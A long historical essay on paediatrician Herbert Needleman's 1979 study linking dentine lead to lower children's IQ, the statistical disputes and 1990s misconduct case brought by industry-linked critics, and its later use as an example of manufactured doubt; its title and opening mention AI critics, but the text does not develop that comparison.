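# Herbert Needleman, the lead industry and the comparison with critics of AI

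## The 1979 lead study and the dispute over its methods

Herbert Needleman (1927–2017) was an American paediatrician and child psychiatrist. In 1979 he reported that, among schoolchildren with no symptoms of lead poisoning, those with more lead in their baby teeth scored lower on intelligence tests and did worse in class. Two psychologists with ties to the lead industry, Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, later accused him of scientific misconduct. A university hearing board cleared him in 1992, although federal investigators found errors in his papers. People concerned about artificial intelligence might cite the case because it is a well-documented example of a dispute over evidence of harm that led to accusations against the researcher. Some critics of AI companies say they now face similar treatment.

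### Lead before 1979

Refiners added lead to petrol to stop engines knocking, and manufacturers put it in house paint. American lead consumption almost doubled between 1940 and 1977, according to *Round and Round It Goes* (Berney, 1993), a history of research on childhood lead exposure. In the early 1970s American cars emitted about 200,000 tons of lead a year, mostly in cities. That figure comes from *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009), a memoir by the two officials who drafted the first health-based limit on lead in petrol for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

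Doctors of the time knew lead poisoning by its symptoms: abdominal pain, nerve damage and, in bad cases, swelling of the brain. These symptoms were associated with blood lead levels of roughly 60 to 80 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL) or more. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lead and the Philadelphia Tooth Fairy Project* recounts that when health departments tested children in run-down housing, they found huge numbers above 40 µg/dL, then the danger line, who had no obvious symptoms. Whether such low-level exposure did any harm was an open question, and for decades the lead industry funded the people best placed to answer it. The industry was the main funder of research on lead and health, Bridbord and Hanson write, and could stop scientists from publishing without its approval. Nearly all the relevant studies of leaded petrol before the early 1970s favoured the industry. Needleman (1998), in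 *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, called Kehoe, a leading researcher of the period, the industry's "designated spokesman". Bridbord, Hanson and Needleman all opposed the industry, which is a reason for some caution about motives, but they agree that it funded the research.

Past exposure was also hard to measure. Lead stays in the blood for only about 30 days, as Gulson notes in *Sources and Intensity of Lead Exposure in Children In Utero*. A blood test on a seven-year-old therefore cannot show how much lead the child swallowed at two. *Neuropsychological dysfunction in children with chronic low-level lead absorption* (1975), an earlier study with this limitation, compared 46 symptom-free children who lived near a smelter and had blood lead of 40 to 68 µg/dL with 78 similar children whose blood lead averaged 27 µg/dL. The more exposed group scored lower on the non-verbal part of the intelligence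 test (95 against 103), but full-scale IQ did not differ. A child whose blood lead had peaked years earlier and then fallen could easily have been placed among the controls.

Like bone, teeth store lead and so provide a record of long-term exposure. Because children shed teeth naturally, researchers could measure that exposure without taking bone biopsies from healthy children.

### From baby teeth to 158 children

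Needleman first tried the method in Philadelphia. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, describes his short 1972 paper on 109 baby teeth. The 69 from inner-city clinics averaged 51.1 parts per million (ppm) of lead, and the 40 from the suburbs averaged 11.1 ppm. The inner-city teeth varied widely (standard deviation 109 ppm), so a few very high values did much to raise their average. Still, lead levels in the teeth plainly differed between places with a lot of lead and places with less.

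Between 1975 and 1978 Needleman and his colleagues recruited first- and second-graders in Chelsea and Somerville, two towns next to Boston. Teachers collected the shed teeth, checked that they came from the right child, and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about each pupil's behaviour, such as whether the child was easily distracted or could follow a sequence of directions. A laboratory measured the lead in the dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (1979), which Needleman wrote with Alan Leviton, Robert Reed and others, reports the results and covers 2,146 children with both a tooth analysis and a teacher's rating.

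Psychological testing takes hours per child, so the team tested only children from the two ends of the range. It looked for candidates in roughly the top tenth of dentine lead (above 24 ppm) and the bottom tenth (below 6 ppm). The Pump Handle gives the limits as 27 and 5.1 ppm, but those appear to be the outer edges of the six bands the researchers used to sort the teachers' ratings. Parents filled in a medical and social history and a questionnaire on their attitudes, and took a vocabulary test as a measure of their own IQ. The children took twelve tests, including reaction time, listening tasks and the revised Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC-R), the standard IQ test of the day.

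The team tested 270 children, but the published comparison used only 158, of whom 58 had high dentine lead and 100 had low. The study's exclusion rules removed the other 112, and these rules later became a central part of the accusation. Needleman's computer program kept a child only if the lead level counted as clearly high or clearly low, the child had no history of head injury or diagnosed lead poisoning, and English was the first and only language at home. A head injury can lower a test score regardless of lead exposure, and so can taking a verbal test in a second language.

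Low-lead children averaged 106.6 on full-scale IQ and high-lead children 102.1. The p-value was 0.03, meaning that if lead made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in a hundred. The gap in verbal IQ was similar (103.9 against 99.3, also p = 0.03), while the non-verbal gap was smaller and missed the usual 5% cut-off (p = 0.08). High-lead children also did worse on three measures of hearing and processing speech and on a measure of attention. The 1979 paper reported that, in classroom ratings of all 2,146 children, poor behaviour became more frequent step by step as dentine lead rose.

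Denison's *Dr. Herbert Needleman, in memoriam* rounds the IQ gap to four points. A gap that size is too small to notice in one child but matters across a population, which is why the finding worried the lead industry even though the children were not ill. If IQ averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15, lowering everyone's score by four points raises the share below 70 from 2.3% to about 4.2% and cuts the share above 130 by about half.

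### Ernhart's criticisms and the replies

The lead industry's research body, the International Lead Zinc Research Organization (ILZRO), was quiet for about six months and then began asking for the raw data. In *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health*, his own account of the affair, Needleman (1992) writes that he refused because he had seen industry technicians distort good data, but that he shared the data with other scientists. His refusal is understandable, but critics who could not see the data had to guess how he had chosen his cases.

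In 1974 Claire Ernhart reported that Black preschoolers on Long Island with more lead in their blood had lower IQs. In 1981 she published a follow-up of the same children in first grade, in which she judged that the effect had gone and that any remaining effects of low-level lead exposure were "minimal". She also criticised Needleman's study in that paper. Needleman objected that her own figures still showed a significant link between school-age blood lead and IQ, which she had attributed to chance. She began to receive ILZRO grants soon after publishing her criticisms. That order matters a little, but the criticisms should be judged on their merits in any case.

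One point of dispute was confounding. Homes with flaking paint and busy roads outside tend to be poorer, and children of poorer and less educated parents score lower on IQ tests for many reasons besides lead, so a gap in scores could appear even if lead had no effect. The 1979 team had measured 39 other variables and reported that none explained the differences. That reply is reasonable but incomplete, because adjustment accounts only for the factors researchers have measured, and only as well as they have measured them. A short vocabulary test, for example, is a crude measure of a parent's intelligence. Adjusting for parental IQ could also hide part of lead's effect if lead had already lowered the parents' scores.

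Ernhart pressed the point hardest over age. A tooth shed later has had longer to take up lead, so age could be tied to exposure. Needleman answered that the WISC-R already scores each child against others of the same age. Ernhart replied that age belonged in the statistical model as well. Needleman pointed out that her own 1981 analysis had left it out, which was inconsistent but did not show that her criticism was wrong. Joel Schwartz, an EPA scientist, gave a better answer by putting age into the model, and said in 1991 that the results were essentially identical.

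The dispute also covered the choice of cases. A researcher who can see the scores before deciding whom to exclude might drop a bright high-lead child over an old bump on the head and keep a bright low-lead child with a similar history. A few dozen such decisions would create a false gap between the groups, and the study left out 112 of 270 children, enough for this to have happened. Needleman replied with the program code quoted earlier, which appeared 24 times in his printouts and applied the same conditions to every child without anyone's judgment. He said this "proved conclusively" that he had fixed the criteria before the study began. The code rules out excluding children case by case, which was the more damaging suspicion, but it doesn't show when he chose the criteria.

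The last complaint was about multiple comparisons. A test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no real effect. In 20 independent tests on pure noise, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Needleman's team had run a dozen psychological tests, some with several parts, plus eleven classroom items. A common and rather strict remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With twelve tests the threshold becomes 0.4%, which an IQ result at p = 0.03 does not meet.

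In the classroom ratings, high-lead children did significantly worse on nine of the eleven items. The 64% figure is the chance of at least one false positive, so it gives no reason to dismiss this result. If the items were independent, chance would produce about half a false positive on average, and the probability of nine or more would be around one in ten billion. But the items are far from independent. One teacher answered all eleven about each child, and a teacher who thinks a boy is scatterbrained will mark him as distractible, disorganised and unable to follow directions. If every item measured the same impression, the eleven tests would amount to one, and chance would make them all significant together 5% of the time. The true probability is somewhere between one in ten billion and one in twenty, and nobody can say where without knowing how strongly the items are correlated. Even the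 lower figure would not rule out confounding, since a difference in home life would push all eleven items the same way.

New data can address all of these disputes. A separate study, *Dentine Lead Concentration As A Predictor Of Neuropsychological Functioning In Inner-City Children*, measured dentine lead in 193 Black children who were tested at age seven and again when they shed their teeth, between ten and fourteen. More lead was associated with lower scores both times, but non-verbal abilities were affected more than verbal ones, the reverse of Needleman's pattern. A Danish group matched high- and low-lead children by sex and by their parents' social position, had a psychologist test them without knowing which group each child was in, and found lower verbal and full-scale IQ in the high-lead group.

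### The Environmental Protection Agency's reviews, 1983 to 1986

EPA had to take a position on the dispute because it was rewriting the scientific document behind its air standard for lead, and it asked both Needleman and Ernhart to take part. Accounts of the outcome conflict. Needleman writes that the agency's outside advisers, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, examined the industry's charges in 1983 and found in his favour, and he quotes their conclusion. According to other accounts, a six-member expert panel that included Scarr did not accept his results or some of Ernhart's in 1983, and the agency accepted Needleman's results only by 1986, after he had reanalysed his data with agency funding.

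The passage that Needleman quotes largely settles this. It cites reanalyses from 1984 and 1985, by Needleman and by EPA's own Office of Policy Analysis, as confirming the published link between dentine lead and IQ, so it can't have been written in 1983. It also describes the reanalyses as a response to the committee's recommendations, so advisers must have asked for more work before they were satisfied. A few paragraphs later, Needleman gives 1986 as the year the charges were settled.

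The agency's documents are consistent with this. Radian Corporation's *Review of Proposed EPA Ambient Lead Criteria Standard Document* (1984), a critique for the Department of Energy, responded to the October 1983 draft, EPA's *Air Quality Criteria for Lead, Volumes 1-4* (1983), which was the first draft for outside review. A second draft followed in 1984. The final text, EPA's *Air Quality Criteria for Lead* (1986), came out that June after two rounds of public comment and three separate critiques by the advisory committee. The most likely sequence is therefore doubt in 1983, reanalysis in 1984 and 1985, and acceptance by 1986. Needleman's account merges these stages and puts the verdict first.

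Although EPA accepted Needleman's paper, it based its case on many studies. It estimated that symptom-free children lost an average of about five IQ points at blood lead levels of 50 to 70 µg/dL, and about four points at 30 to 50. It called the evidence below 30 "quite mixed," with differences of one or two points that were often much smaller than the effects of other social and inherited factors. EPA also cautioned that dentine lead might be a good index of total exposure but tracked blood lead only loosely, which made it hard to convert Needleman's result into a blood level that a regulator could use.

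### What became of the finding

In 1990 Needleman and colleagues reported on 132 of the 270 children they had tested, by then young adults. Those whose dentine lead had been above 20 ppm were more likely to have left high school without graduating, with adjusted odds about seven times as high, and more likely to have a reading disability. The estimate for dropping out was imprecise because the sample was small, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to about 41. The team had also lost touch with half the original group, though that would make the results misleading only if the relationship between lead and schooling was different in that half.

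Stronger evidence came from researchers who followed children from infancy and repeatedly measured lead in their blood instead of their teeth. By the early 1990s more than a dozen groups had reported harm at lower and lower levels, according to LEAD Action News, an advocacy group's newsletter, which also quotes a National Academy of Sciences report to the same effect. For *Intellectual Impairment in Children with Blood Lead Concentrations below 10 µg* (2003), Canfield, Henderson and colleagues measured blood lead in 172 children in Rochester, New York, up to seven times between six months and five years of age, and tested their IQ at three and five. They listed their confounders in advance, including the mother's IQ, household income and a scored inventory of the home, which answers the complaint that a researcher might try different models until one gives the desired result.

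Each extra microgram per decilitre of lifetime average blood lead was associated with a loss of 0.46 IQ points. Among the 101 children who had never reached 10 µg/dL, then the official level of concern, the loss per microgram was 1.37 points, about three times as large. The confidence interval for the second estimate, 0.17 to 2.56, comes close to zero. Nearly two-thirds of the households in the sample lived on $15,000 a year or less, so confounding remained a concern.

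A much larger data set produced similar results. *Low-level environmental lead exposure and children's intellectual function* (2005) pooled data on 1,333 children from seven such cohorts in several countries. It estimated a loss of 3.9 IQ points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 µg/dL, and only 1.9 more between 10 and 20. It is unusual for a poison to do more damage per unit at low doses, and critics focused on this. Teresa Bowers and Barbara Beck argued in 2006 that the curve was a statistical by-product of relating blood lead, which is heavily skewed, to IQ, which is not. The pooling team disputed this. Bowers and Beck's objection was to the shape of the curve, and a shallower slope at low doses would still mean a loss of IQ. The literature also contained plain mistakes. EPA (2015), defending a study it had used for its newer air standard, acknowledged three errors in the publication and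 said it had dealt with them, after seven reviews by its advisory committee.

Needleman's paper helped change what officials thought they were protecting children from, but other evidence and motives also contributed to the removal of lead from petrol and paint. Admirers sometimes give him credit for the removal itself, though it began before his 1979 study. EPA issued its first health-based limit on lead in petrol in December 1973, and new cars needed lead-free fuel anyway because lead ruins catalytic converters. The federal ban on lead in house paint took effect in 1978. The deepest cut in petrol, to 0.1 gram a gallon, did come after the study, but EPA (1985) announced it a year before the agency finished the document that accepted his results.

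Americans' exposure to lead clearly fell. The Congressional Research Service's *Revising the National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Lead* reports that national lead emissions dropped from 224,100 tons in 1970 to 1,300 in 2007. Bridbord and Hanson report that the share of American children aged one to five with more than 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood fell by 98% between the late 1970s and 1999–2002.

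The Centers for Disease Control also lowered its threshold for blood lead, from 30 to 25 µg/dL while EPA was still reviewing Needleman's study, then to 10 in 1991, 5 in 2012 and 3.5 in October 2021. The current figure is a reference level used to identify the most exposed 2.5% of young children. The agency does not present it as safe, because no one has found a safe level of lead.

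## The misconduct case, 1990 to 1994

The accusations grew out of a lawsuit. Builders in Midvale, Utah, had put houses on land where a defunct lead mill once dumped its tailings, the ground-up waste from ore processing. The federal government sued three companies under the Superfund Act, which makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites, and the Justice Department hired Needleman as an expert witness. The companies hired Ernhart and Scarr, a psychologist at the University of Virginia who had sat on the EPA panel that reviewed Needleman's work in 1983.

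### From the lawsuit to the complaint

Because Needleman would be relying on his own data, the court let the defence experts examine it. Needleman writes that they came to his laboratory for two days to look at the raw data. Steven Milloy, a columnist hostile to Needleman, gives the accusers' version in Fox News' *Integrity in Science Award Is Neither*. He says Needleman refused them the raw data and the codebook that explained his printouts, and they had to copy pages of figures by hand. A Justice Department lawyer asked the experts not to discuss their findings outside the case, and Ernhart refused and left.

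The companies settled in November 1990 for $63 million. Milloy writes that shortly before the settlement, the Justice Department tried to make the two psychologists return or destroy their data and reports. A federal judge ruled for the psychologists in April 1991, remarking that the only harm Needleman had alleged "appears to be the risk of academic criticism". The judge's remark was fair. Needleman later complained that disputes over method belong in journals, but critics can hardly pursue them there without the data.

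Ernhart and Scarr set out their findings in a long document. David Geneson, a lawyer at the Washington firm Hunton and Williams, forwarded it to the misconduct office of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had paid for some of Needleman's research. According to Needleman, the document also went to defence lawyers in several lead damage cases.

### How a dispute over method became a misconduct charge

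As Needleman understood the document, it made three main criticisms: poor control of confounders, biased selection of cases and too many statistical tests. Ernhart had been making most of this case for a decade. The suggestion that he had skewed his results on purpose was new, and doing so would have been dishonest whether or not lead harms children. *Science* reported in August 1991 that Scarr had concluded from the printouts that Needleman's first analysis showed no link between lead and IQ, and that he then discarded explanatory variables until "he got the results he wanted". She also alleged that he had looked at each child's lead level and IQ before deciding whether to keep the child in the study.

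Federal rules allowed for such a complaint. After congressional committees held hearings on research fraud in the mid-1980s, the Public Health Service, which includes NIH, issued a rule on misconduct in August 1989. It covered fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and also "other practices that seriously deviate" from what scientists commonly accept in proposing, conducting or reporting research. It excluded honest error and honest differences in interpreting or judging data. An accuser could therefore win without showing that anyone had made up data. Scarr seems to have had the clause on serious deviation in mind when she said, in a lecture at the Massachusetts Mental Health Center on 30 October 1991, that they had reported Needleman because of "significant deviations from normal scientific practice".

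An honest choice of statistical model and a dishonest one can produce much the same results. *Expert statistical testimony and epidemiological evidence* (Fienberg, Glymour and Scheines, 2003) gives an example in a fictional trial that uses Needleman's data. With 17 other variables in the model, IQ fell by 0.152 points for each extra unit of dentine lead (p = 0.056). With only the five that Needleman had selected for a reanalysis in 1985, it fell by 0.163 points (p = 0.022). The estimated harm hardly changed, but in the smaller model the result became significant at the conventional 5% level. A suspicious reader would notice the p-value and a sympathetic one the stable estimate, but neither could tell from the numbers why the researcher had preferred the smaller model.

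Kuehn (2004), in *Suppression of Environmental Science*, draws on the social scientist Brian Martin's distinction between ordinary debate, such as writing to a scientist or a journal to criticise an argument, and complaints to the scientist's employer or funder, which look like attempts to apply pressure. By that test the complaint against Needleman looks like pressure, but so does every honest report of fraud, since employers and funders investigate fraud. A better test is whether the accusers had evidence of dishonesty or only of a debatable choice.

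The present definition of misconduct is narrower. The version the government adopted in 2005, which Pascal describes in *The Office of Research Integrity*, covers only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Departure from accepted practice is no longer misconduct in itself, but an institution must prove it to make a finding of misconduct, and must also prove that the researcher acted "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly". The rule excludes honest error and differences of opinion, although an accused researcher who uses either as a defence must prove it. A 2024 revision kept the three categories and the exclusion.

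A complaint like the one against Needleman could still be considered, because falsification includes omitting data in a way that makes the published record inaccurate. Scarr's allegation about how Needleman selected children would fit that description if she could show he had done it knowingly or recklessly, but a complaint that he should have used a different model would not.

### The inquiry and the fight for an open hearing

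In October 1991 the dean of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school told Needleman that NIH had instructed the university to open an inquiry. A three-member panel reported in December that it "found no evidence of fraud, falsification or plagiarism" but was "not able at this time to exclude the possibility" of misconduct "in terms of misrepresentation".

*Lead Lies and Data Tape*, in Newsweek, gives more of the panel's reasoning, as the magazine's reporters had obtained the document. The panel found problems with how Needleman decided which children to include, but attributed them to a lack of rigour rather than misconduct. It found his statistical model "questionable", and on that basis the university moved to a full investigation. The case therefore went forward on the point that most resembled an ordinary scientific disagreement. A government official who pursued research fraud told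 the magazine that when a case comes down to the choice of model, "it gets real hard to believe a misconduct charge".

Needleman found the panel's conclusion inexplicable. Its form is easier to defend than he allows, because an inquiry only screens a charge, and a panel that cannot rule the charge out has reason to pass it on. He had a stronger complaint about what followed. He sent the dean a rebuttal, the dean gave it to the same panel, and the panel dismissed his material as "not directly relevant".

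He also protested that the university was ignoring EPA's earlier dismissal of the same charges. This was a weaker argument. *Estimating Latent Causal Influences* (Scheines, 2001) recounts that the agency's reviewers had at first concluded that his data neither supported nor rejected the claim of harm. They were also judging the strength of his evidence, not whether he had reported it honestly.

A five-member faculty board took over in February 1992. Needleman asked for experts in epidemiology and behavioural toxicology, the two fields his study spanned, and the university told him they were unnecessary. He also asked it to replace two members. One was a developmental psychologist whose committee work overlapped with Scarr's and who often cited her, and the other had directed an environmental science centre at Ernhart's university. The university refused this too. These ties were fairly weak,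 and both men later joined a unanimous decision in his favour.

Needleman most wanted an open hearing. When an administrator told the Faculty Senate that the university had to "protect the process", Needleman answered that a process has no nervous system. He said closed hearings exist to protect the accused, and that he, the accused, wanted an open one. Two faculty bodies backed him unanimously, and almost 400 scientists signed a petition. Morton Lippmann, who had headed the EPA review panel, wrote to NIH of a "continuing vendetta" against Needleman.

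At the start of April, Needleman sued the university and NIH for violating his right to due process. The university then agreed to its first open misconduct hearing. Education Week reported at the time that he faced penalties ranging from a letter of reprimand to a published retraction of his findings.

### The hearing of 13 and 14 April 1992

The accusers appeared as witnesses, with Geneson beside them, after long negotiations with the university. Needleman questioned them himself before an audience of scientists, faculty and reporters. The exchanges below come from the transcript, but Needleman chose which parts to publish.

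Needleman and Ernhart discussed age again. When he asked whether her own 1981 paper had included age in its model, she said her study was "irrelevant to the issues here today". She had published her criticisms in 1981 and examined the printouts in 1990, so he asked whether she had decided that he misrepresented his data before she had seen it. She declined to answer on her lawyer's advice.

Then he showed her the exclusion code, which she did not recall seeing. Needleman thought nobody looking for problems in case selection could have missed it, because it appeared at the top of every analysis. The oversight is easier to understand if Milloy is right that she worked without a codebook and copied by hand. But it still means she had accused him of biased selection without understanding how the cases were selected.

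The code did not show when Needleman had chosen his criteria for excluding children. But Hugh Pitcher, an econometrician who had analysed the data while at EPA, told Newsweek that the criteria were in the study's protocol and that the team applied them before it knew the children's IQs. Schwartz, the EPA scientist, put the roughly 100 excluded children back into the analysis and told Education Week that Needleman's conclusions still held. This is the best reply to the charge, because excluding the children cannot have created an effect that persists when they are included.

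In a public lecture in October, while the inquiry was under way, Scarr had said that the data had "been massaged, to put it mildly". At the hearing she said that she "had suspicions". Needleman asked if she was certain that he had selected cases knowing how they would affect the result. She said he had had the opportunity, and added, "I don't know what you did." William Cooley, the board's chairman, then asked whether her position was that she had ample basis for suspicion but "no specific charges of misconduct". She agreed. Her suspicion was a good reason to ask for an inquiry, but a poor basis for saying publicly that the data had been massaged.

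### The verdicts and the corrections

On 20 May 1992 the hearing board unanimously found no evidence of scientific misconduct. In a Fox News column, Milloy attributes much harsher language to the university, including "deliberate misrepresentation" and "substandard science", but does not say whether the inquiry panel or the hearing board used it. If the board found deliberate misrepresentation, its verdict is hard to understand, because deliberately misreporting a study seems to clearly meet the 1989 definition of misconduct. But Milloy is an opponent of Needleman, and the phrases he selected are weak evidence that the board made such a finding.

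The federal review ran for almost two more years. In March 1994, *Health Column* reported that the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which had taken over such cases from NIH, had found Needleman not guilty of scientific misconduct (Sklaroff, 1994). ORI also found that he had misrepresented details of how he conducted the research and had misplotted results in published graphs. It ruled that he should correct these errors in the journals concerned.

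Milloy quotes ORI as calling the results "difficult to explain as honest error". If the quotation is fair, the office had real doubts, since the definition of misconduct excluded honest error. But failing to find an innocent explanation does not prove misconduct. The office was also willing to make misconduct findings in this period. *Policies and Initiatives Aimed at Addressing Research Misconduct in High-Income Countries* recounts that ORI found that Thereza Imanishi-Kari, a biologist, had fabricated data, and that a federal appeals panel overturned the finding in 1996.

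People on both sides have since slanted their accounts of the outcome. Scarr wrote in an autobiographical essay in 2001 that Needleman "was found guilty of misrepresentation and had to retract research reports". He published corrections, which leave a paper standing, and retracted nothing. ORI did find that he had misrepresented details of his procedures, so "misrepresentation" has a basis, but "guilty" implies a finding of misconduct, which no investigating body made.

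Needleman's supporters, by contrast, understated the problems with his work. The Alliance to End Childhood Lead Poisoning, which he had founded, wrote in LEAD Action News' *Lead Industry Accusations Don't Hold Water* (1994) that ORI had criticised "a few methodological and reporting issues". In 2009 the psychologist Colleen Moore reduced the matter to one graph that was "slightly in error". Sklaroff's report describes a more serious problem, which was that several articles misstated how Needleman had done the work.

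### The accusers' defence and the industry's money

Ernhart, Scarr and Geneson published their account in the journal *Ethics & Behavior* in 1993. They presented themselves as whistleblowers and argued that the procedures for investigating misconduct needed revision. Needleman replied in the same journal, and they answered him in *Of whistleblowers, investigators, and judges* (1993). They complained that he had ignored their main argument, attacked their motives, and relied on legitimate debates about lead and on testimonials from colleagues "who cannot know about misconduct in his research".

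The rejoinder is right about the testimonials. Needleman often pointed out that other researchers had replicated his work more than a dozen times. Replication is good evidence that lead harms children, but it cannot show that he described his procedures accurately in the 1979 paper, and according to ORI some of his published descriptions were inaccurate. Ernhart had made a similar point to Newsweek when she said that Needleman didn't feel it necessary "to do things the way you're supposed to". The rejoinder is much less persuasive when it refers to "his scientific misconduct" as an established fact, the year after the hearing board cleared him.

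The lead industry's funding of Ernhart is fairly well documented. In his 1993 reply, Needleman wrote that she had received $375,000 from ILZRO over seven years. Ernhart gave Education Week a similar account, of about $60,000 a year for about six years, or roughly $360,000 in total. According to Needleman, she also testified to EPA on behalf of the lead industry in April 1982 and said there was no valid health reason to ban lead in petrol. Scarr had testified for the industry too, but Newsweek mentions research grants only to Ernhart.

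The lawyers are another documented link. Hunton and Williams had represented Du Pont and the Ethyl Corporation when the companies contested the regulation of lead additives. Geneson forwarded the complaint, represented the accusers at the hearing and co-wrote their article. At the hearing, Ernhart refused to say who was paying her legal bills. A newspaper reported the next day that a trust fund was paying them and that neither accuser knew who had contributed to it.

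A law firm with lead-industry clients helped bring the complaint, and an undisclosed party paid for the accusers' lawyers, but this does not establish that a lead company planned the complaint or that the accusers were insincere. Ernhart made her criticisms before she received her grants, and an industry can find sincere critics to fund.

Clark Glymour, a philosopher of science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, sided with Needleman on the statistics, which makes his view of Needleman's critics useful here. In *Galileo in Pittsburgh* (2010), he noted that people sometimes dismiss Scarr and Ernhart as tools of the lead industry, and wrote, "I know of no evidence that they were other than sincere." He thought they were wrong about the method, and the stable estimate in the fictional trial he staged with Fienberg and Scheines supports him on this.

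### What the case cost, and the reforms Needleman proposed

The case did little to slow lead policy. The Centers for Disease Control lowered its blood lead threshold in the year the inquiry began, and Schwartz told Newsweek that the EPA no longer used Needleman's study because newer research had found effects at lower levels. Defence lawyers in damage suits probably had more to gain from suspicion of a leading expert witness than anyone trying to influence regulators did.

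The case harmed Needleman mostly by taking up his time and attention. He told Goodman, in *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds*, that he had "no original ideas" while it was pending. Goodman interviewed ten researchers whom investigators had cleared, and most thought the system too ready to presume guilt. About 70% of the cases that reached ORI ended with the accused cleared. That figure doesn't show how many of the complaints were malicious, but it does mean that innocent researchers who were accused usually went through an ordeal like Needleman's.

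In his 1992 article, Needleman accepted that misconduct was "disturbingly common" and that science needed better policing. He wanted universities to start by screening out frivolous or harassing charges. If a case went forward, the accused should receive specific written charges, each a single claim that evidence could disprove, and a lawyer paid for by the university. Outside experts should form the majority of any panel, and the accused should be able to challenge members for cause, as with a jury. He also asked for clear rules on evidence and the burden of proof, and for full cross-examination of accusers. The accused should decide whether the hearing was open or closed.

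The 2005 federal rule met part of this. It put the burden of proving misconduct on the institution or ORI, and it protected complainants only if they acted in good faith, meaning that a reasonable person with the same information could have believed the charge. But it required confidentiality for both sides rather than openness. Pascal defends confidentiality, arguing that publicity exposes complainants to retaliation and damages the accused even when the charge fails. Needleman in effect answered that the accused should be free to risk the publicity, but this would not protect a complainant who fears retaliation.

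He also advised young researchers to discuss possible bias with a statistician early in a project, record the discussion in a bound book, keep minutes of staff meetings and document every change to the protocol. With a dated record from the 1970s listing the grounds for excluding a child, he could have quickly answered Scarr's most serious allegation.

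## How writers on manufactured doubt have used the case

Historians and public health researchers often cite Needleman's case as an example of manufactured doubt, an industry's deliberate effort to make evidence of harm look weaker or more disputed than it is. Proving that the effort was deliberate is difficult because honest critics, on whom science depends, also make evidence look weaker. To show that a company spread doubts it did not share, a historian usually needs the company's internal papers, which seldom become public except through lawsuits.

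### Where an attack on a person fits

*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) compares tactics used by five industries and organisations to help readers recognise new instances of them. *The disinformation playbook* (Reed, Hendlin and colleagues, 2021) sorts such tactics into five groups: producing biased research or hiding bad results, exaggerating uncertainty, harassing scientists, buying credibility from universities, and influencing officials.

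Most of these methods do not target the opposing scientist. A company can pay for friendly studies or demand a standard of proof that the evidence will never meet. *The Science for Profit Model* describes how tobacco companies promoted a rule that regulators should reject any study showing less than a doubling of risk. Second-hand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer by roughly 20% and of heart disease by roughly 30%, so the rule would have excluded studies showing these effects, however good they were. Heart disease is a common cause of death, so a 30% increase in risk still means many deaths, just as a loss of four IQ points matters across a population.

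Needleman thought the lead industry attacked him to discredit the wider evidence without having to answer it. He explained this in a 2005 interview with the historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, which Macedo-Ribeiro, Almeida and colleagues (2025) translated into Portuguese as *Enfrentando a Indústria do Chumbo*. By 1990, he said, about thirty papers had reached the same conclusion as his. The industry could not contest them all, but if it discredited his, the rest might collapse or need fundamental revision. He was guessing at the motive, and the plan would have been scientifically weak because the later studies took their own measurements of different children, though it might have worked better on a jury.

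A misconduct charge takes up far more of a researcher's time than a critical article does. The university padlocked Needleman's files, and he had to telephone an official whenever he wanted to look at his own data. An alcohol researcher interviewed for *The ubiquitous experience of alcohol industry involvement in science* described an outside expert auditing everything the team had produced. The team got through the audit, the researcher said, but it "certainly slowed us down". Colleagues may also avoid the accused researcher. Needleman recalled that the dean of public health, a friend, did not speak to him for months and later admitted he had been afraid.

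The charge also casts doubt on the finding before anyone reaches a verdict. Readers are less likely to discount an investigation by the researcher's own university than a complaint from a company whose sales the study threatens, although a university may have to investigate even a weak charge.

The psychologist Gretchen LeFever's case shows how much harm a failed accusation can do. She had reported that, according to parents, 17% of pupils in some Virginia schools had been diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In March 2004 a prominent psychologist with income from drug companies wrote that her findings "deserve investigation", and within weeks an anonymous letter accused her of inflating them. Her medical school told reporters she was under investigation. A committee cleared her in July, having found one discrepancy in how an article described a survey question,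 but her programme ended the following year. This is her side of the story, from *Shooting the Messenger* (Watson, Arcona and colleagues, 2013), of which she is the first author under her married name. She doesn't identify who wrote the letter.

### Markowitz and Rosner's documents

Markowitz and Rosner did much to establish the lead industry as a standard example of manufactured doubt. In their 2002 book *Deceit and Denial*, they argued that the makers of lead paint and of vinyl chloride, a chemical used in plastics, had known of the dangers and deceived the public about them.

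Rosner and Markowitz got their evidence largely from lawsuits. Families had sued New York City over lead paint in public housing, and the city had then sued the paint pigment manufacturers. Over seven years the city collected hundreds of thousands of pages, mostly from the Lead Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade body. It hired the two historians to read them and write an affidavit. *The Trials and Tribulations of Two Historians* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2009) says that company representatives discussed the danger of lead paint to children as early as 1930, and that marketing campaigns presented the paint as safe for children's walls and furniture.

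The vinyl chloride papers came from a lawyer in Louisiana whose client's husband had died of a rare liver cancer. They showed that the industry learned in 1973 that the chemical caused cancer in animals even at low exposures, and did not tell regulators. In one document, a trade association worried that a legal memo "could be construed as evidence of an illegal conspiracy by industry".

The companies' internal documents are strong sources because the companies wrote them for themselves. The historians were not neutral, since they worked for the side suing the companies. Both testified for Rhode Island in a case against the pigment manufacturers, which the state won before a jury but lost in its Supreme Court. But they have put thousands of pages online, where critics can check their reading. In later work on talc, they used litigation records to show that a paid Johnson & Johnson consultant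 had written a commentary in *The Lancet* without disclosing the connection. The journal investigated and retracted the commentary, according to John Jay College's *Research Professor Gerald Markowitz Prompts Rare Lancet Retraction*.

Even internal papers may not show whether someone was sincere. During the Rhode Island case, a company lawyer asked Rosner whether he had evidence that the trade association's secretary disbelieved his own reassurances about lead. Rosner thought it very odd that a man with so much information would suspect nothing, but he conceded, "I have no idea how to get to the soul of that man." The minutes can establish what the secretary had heard, which is usually enough to show that a company knew of a possible danger.

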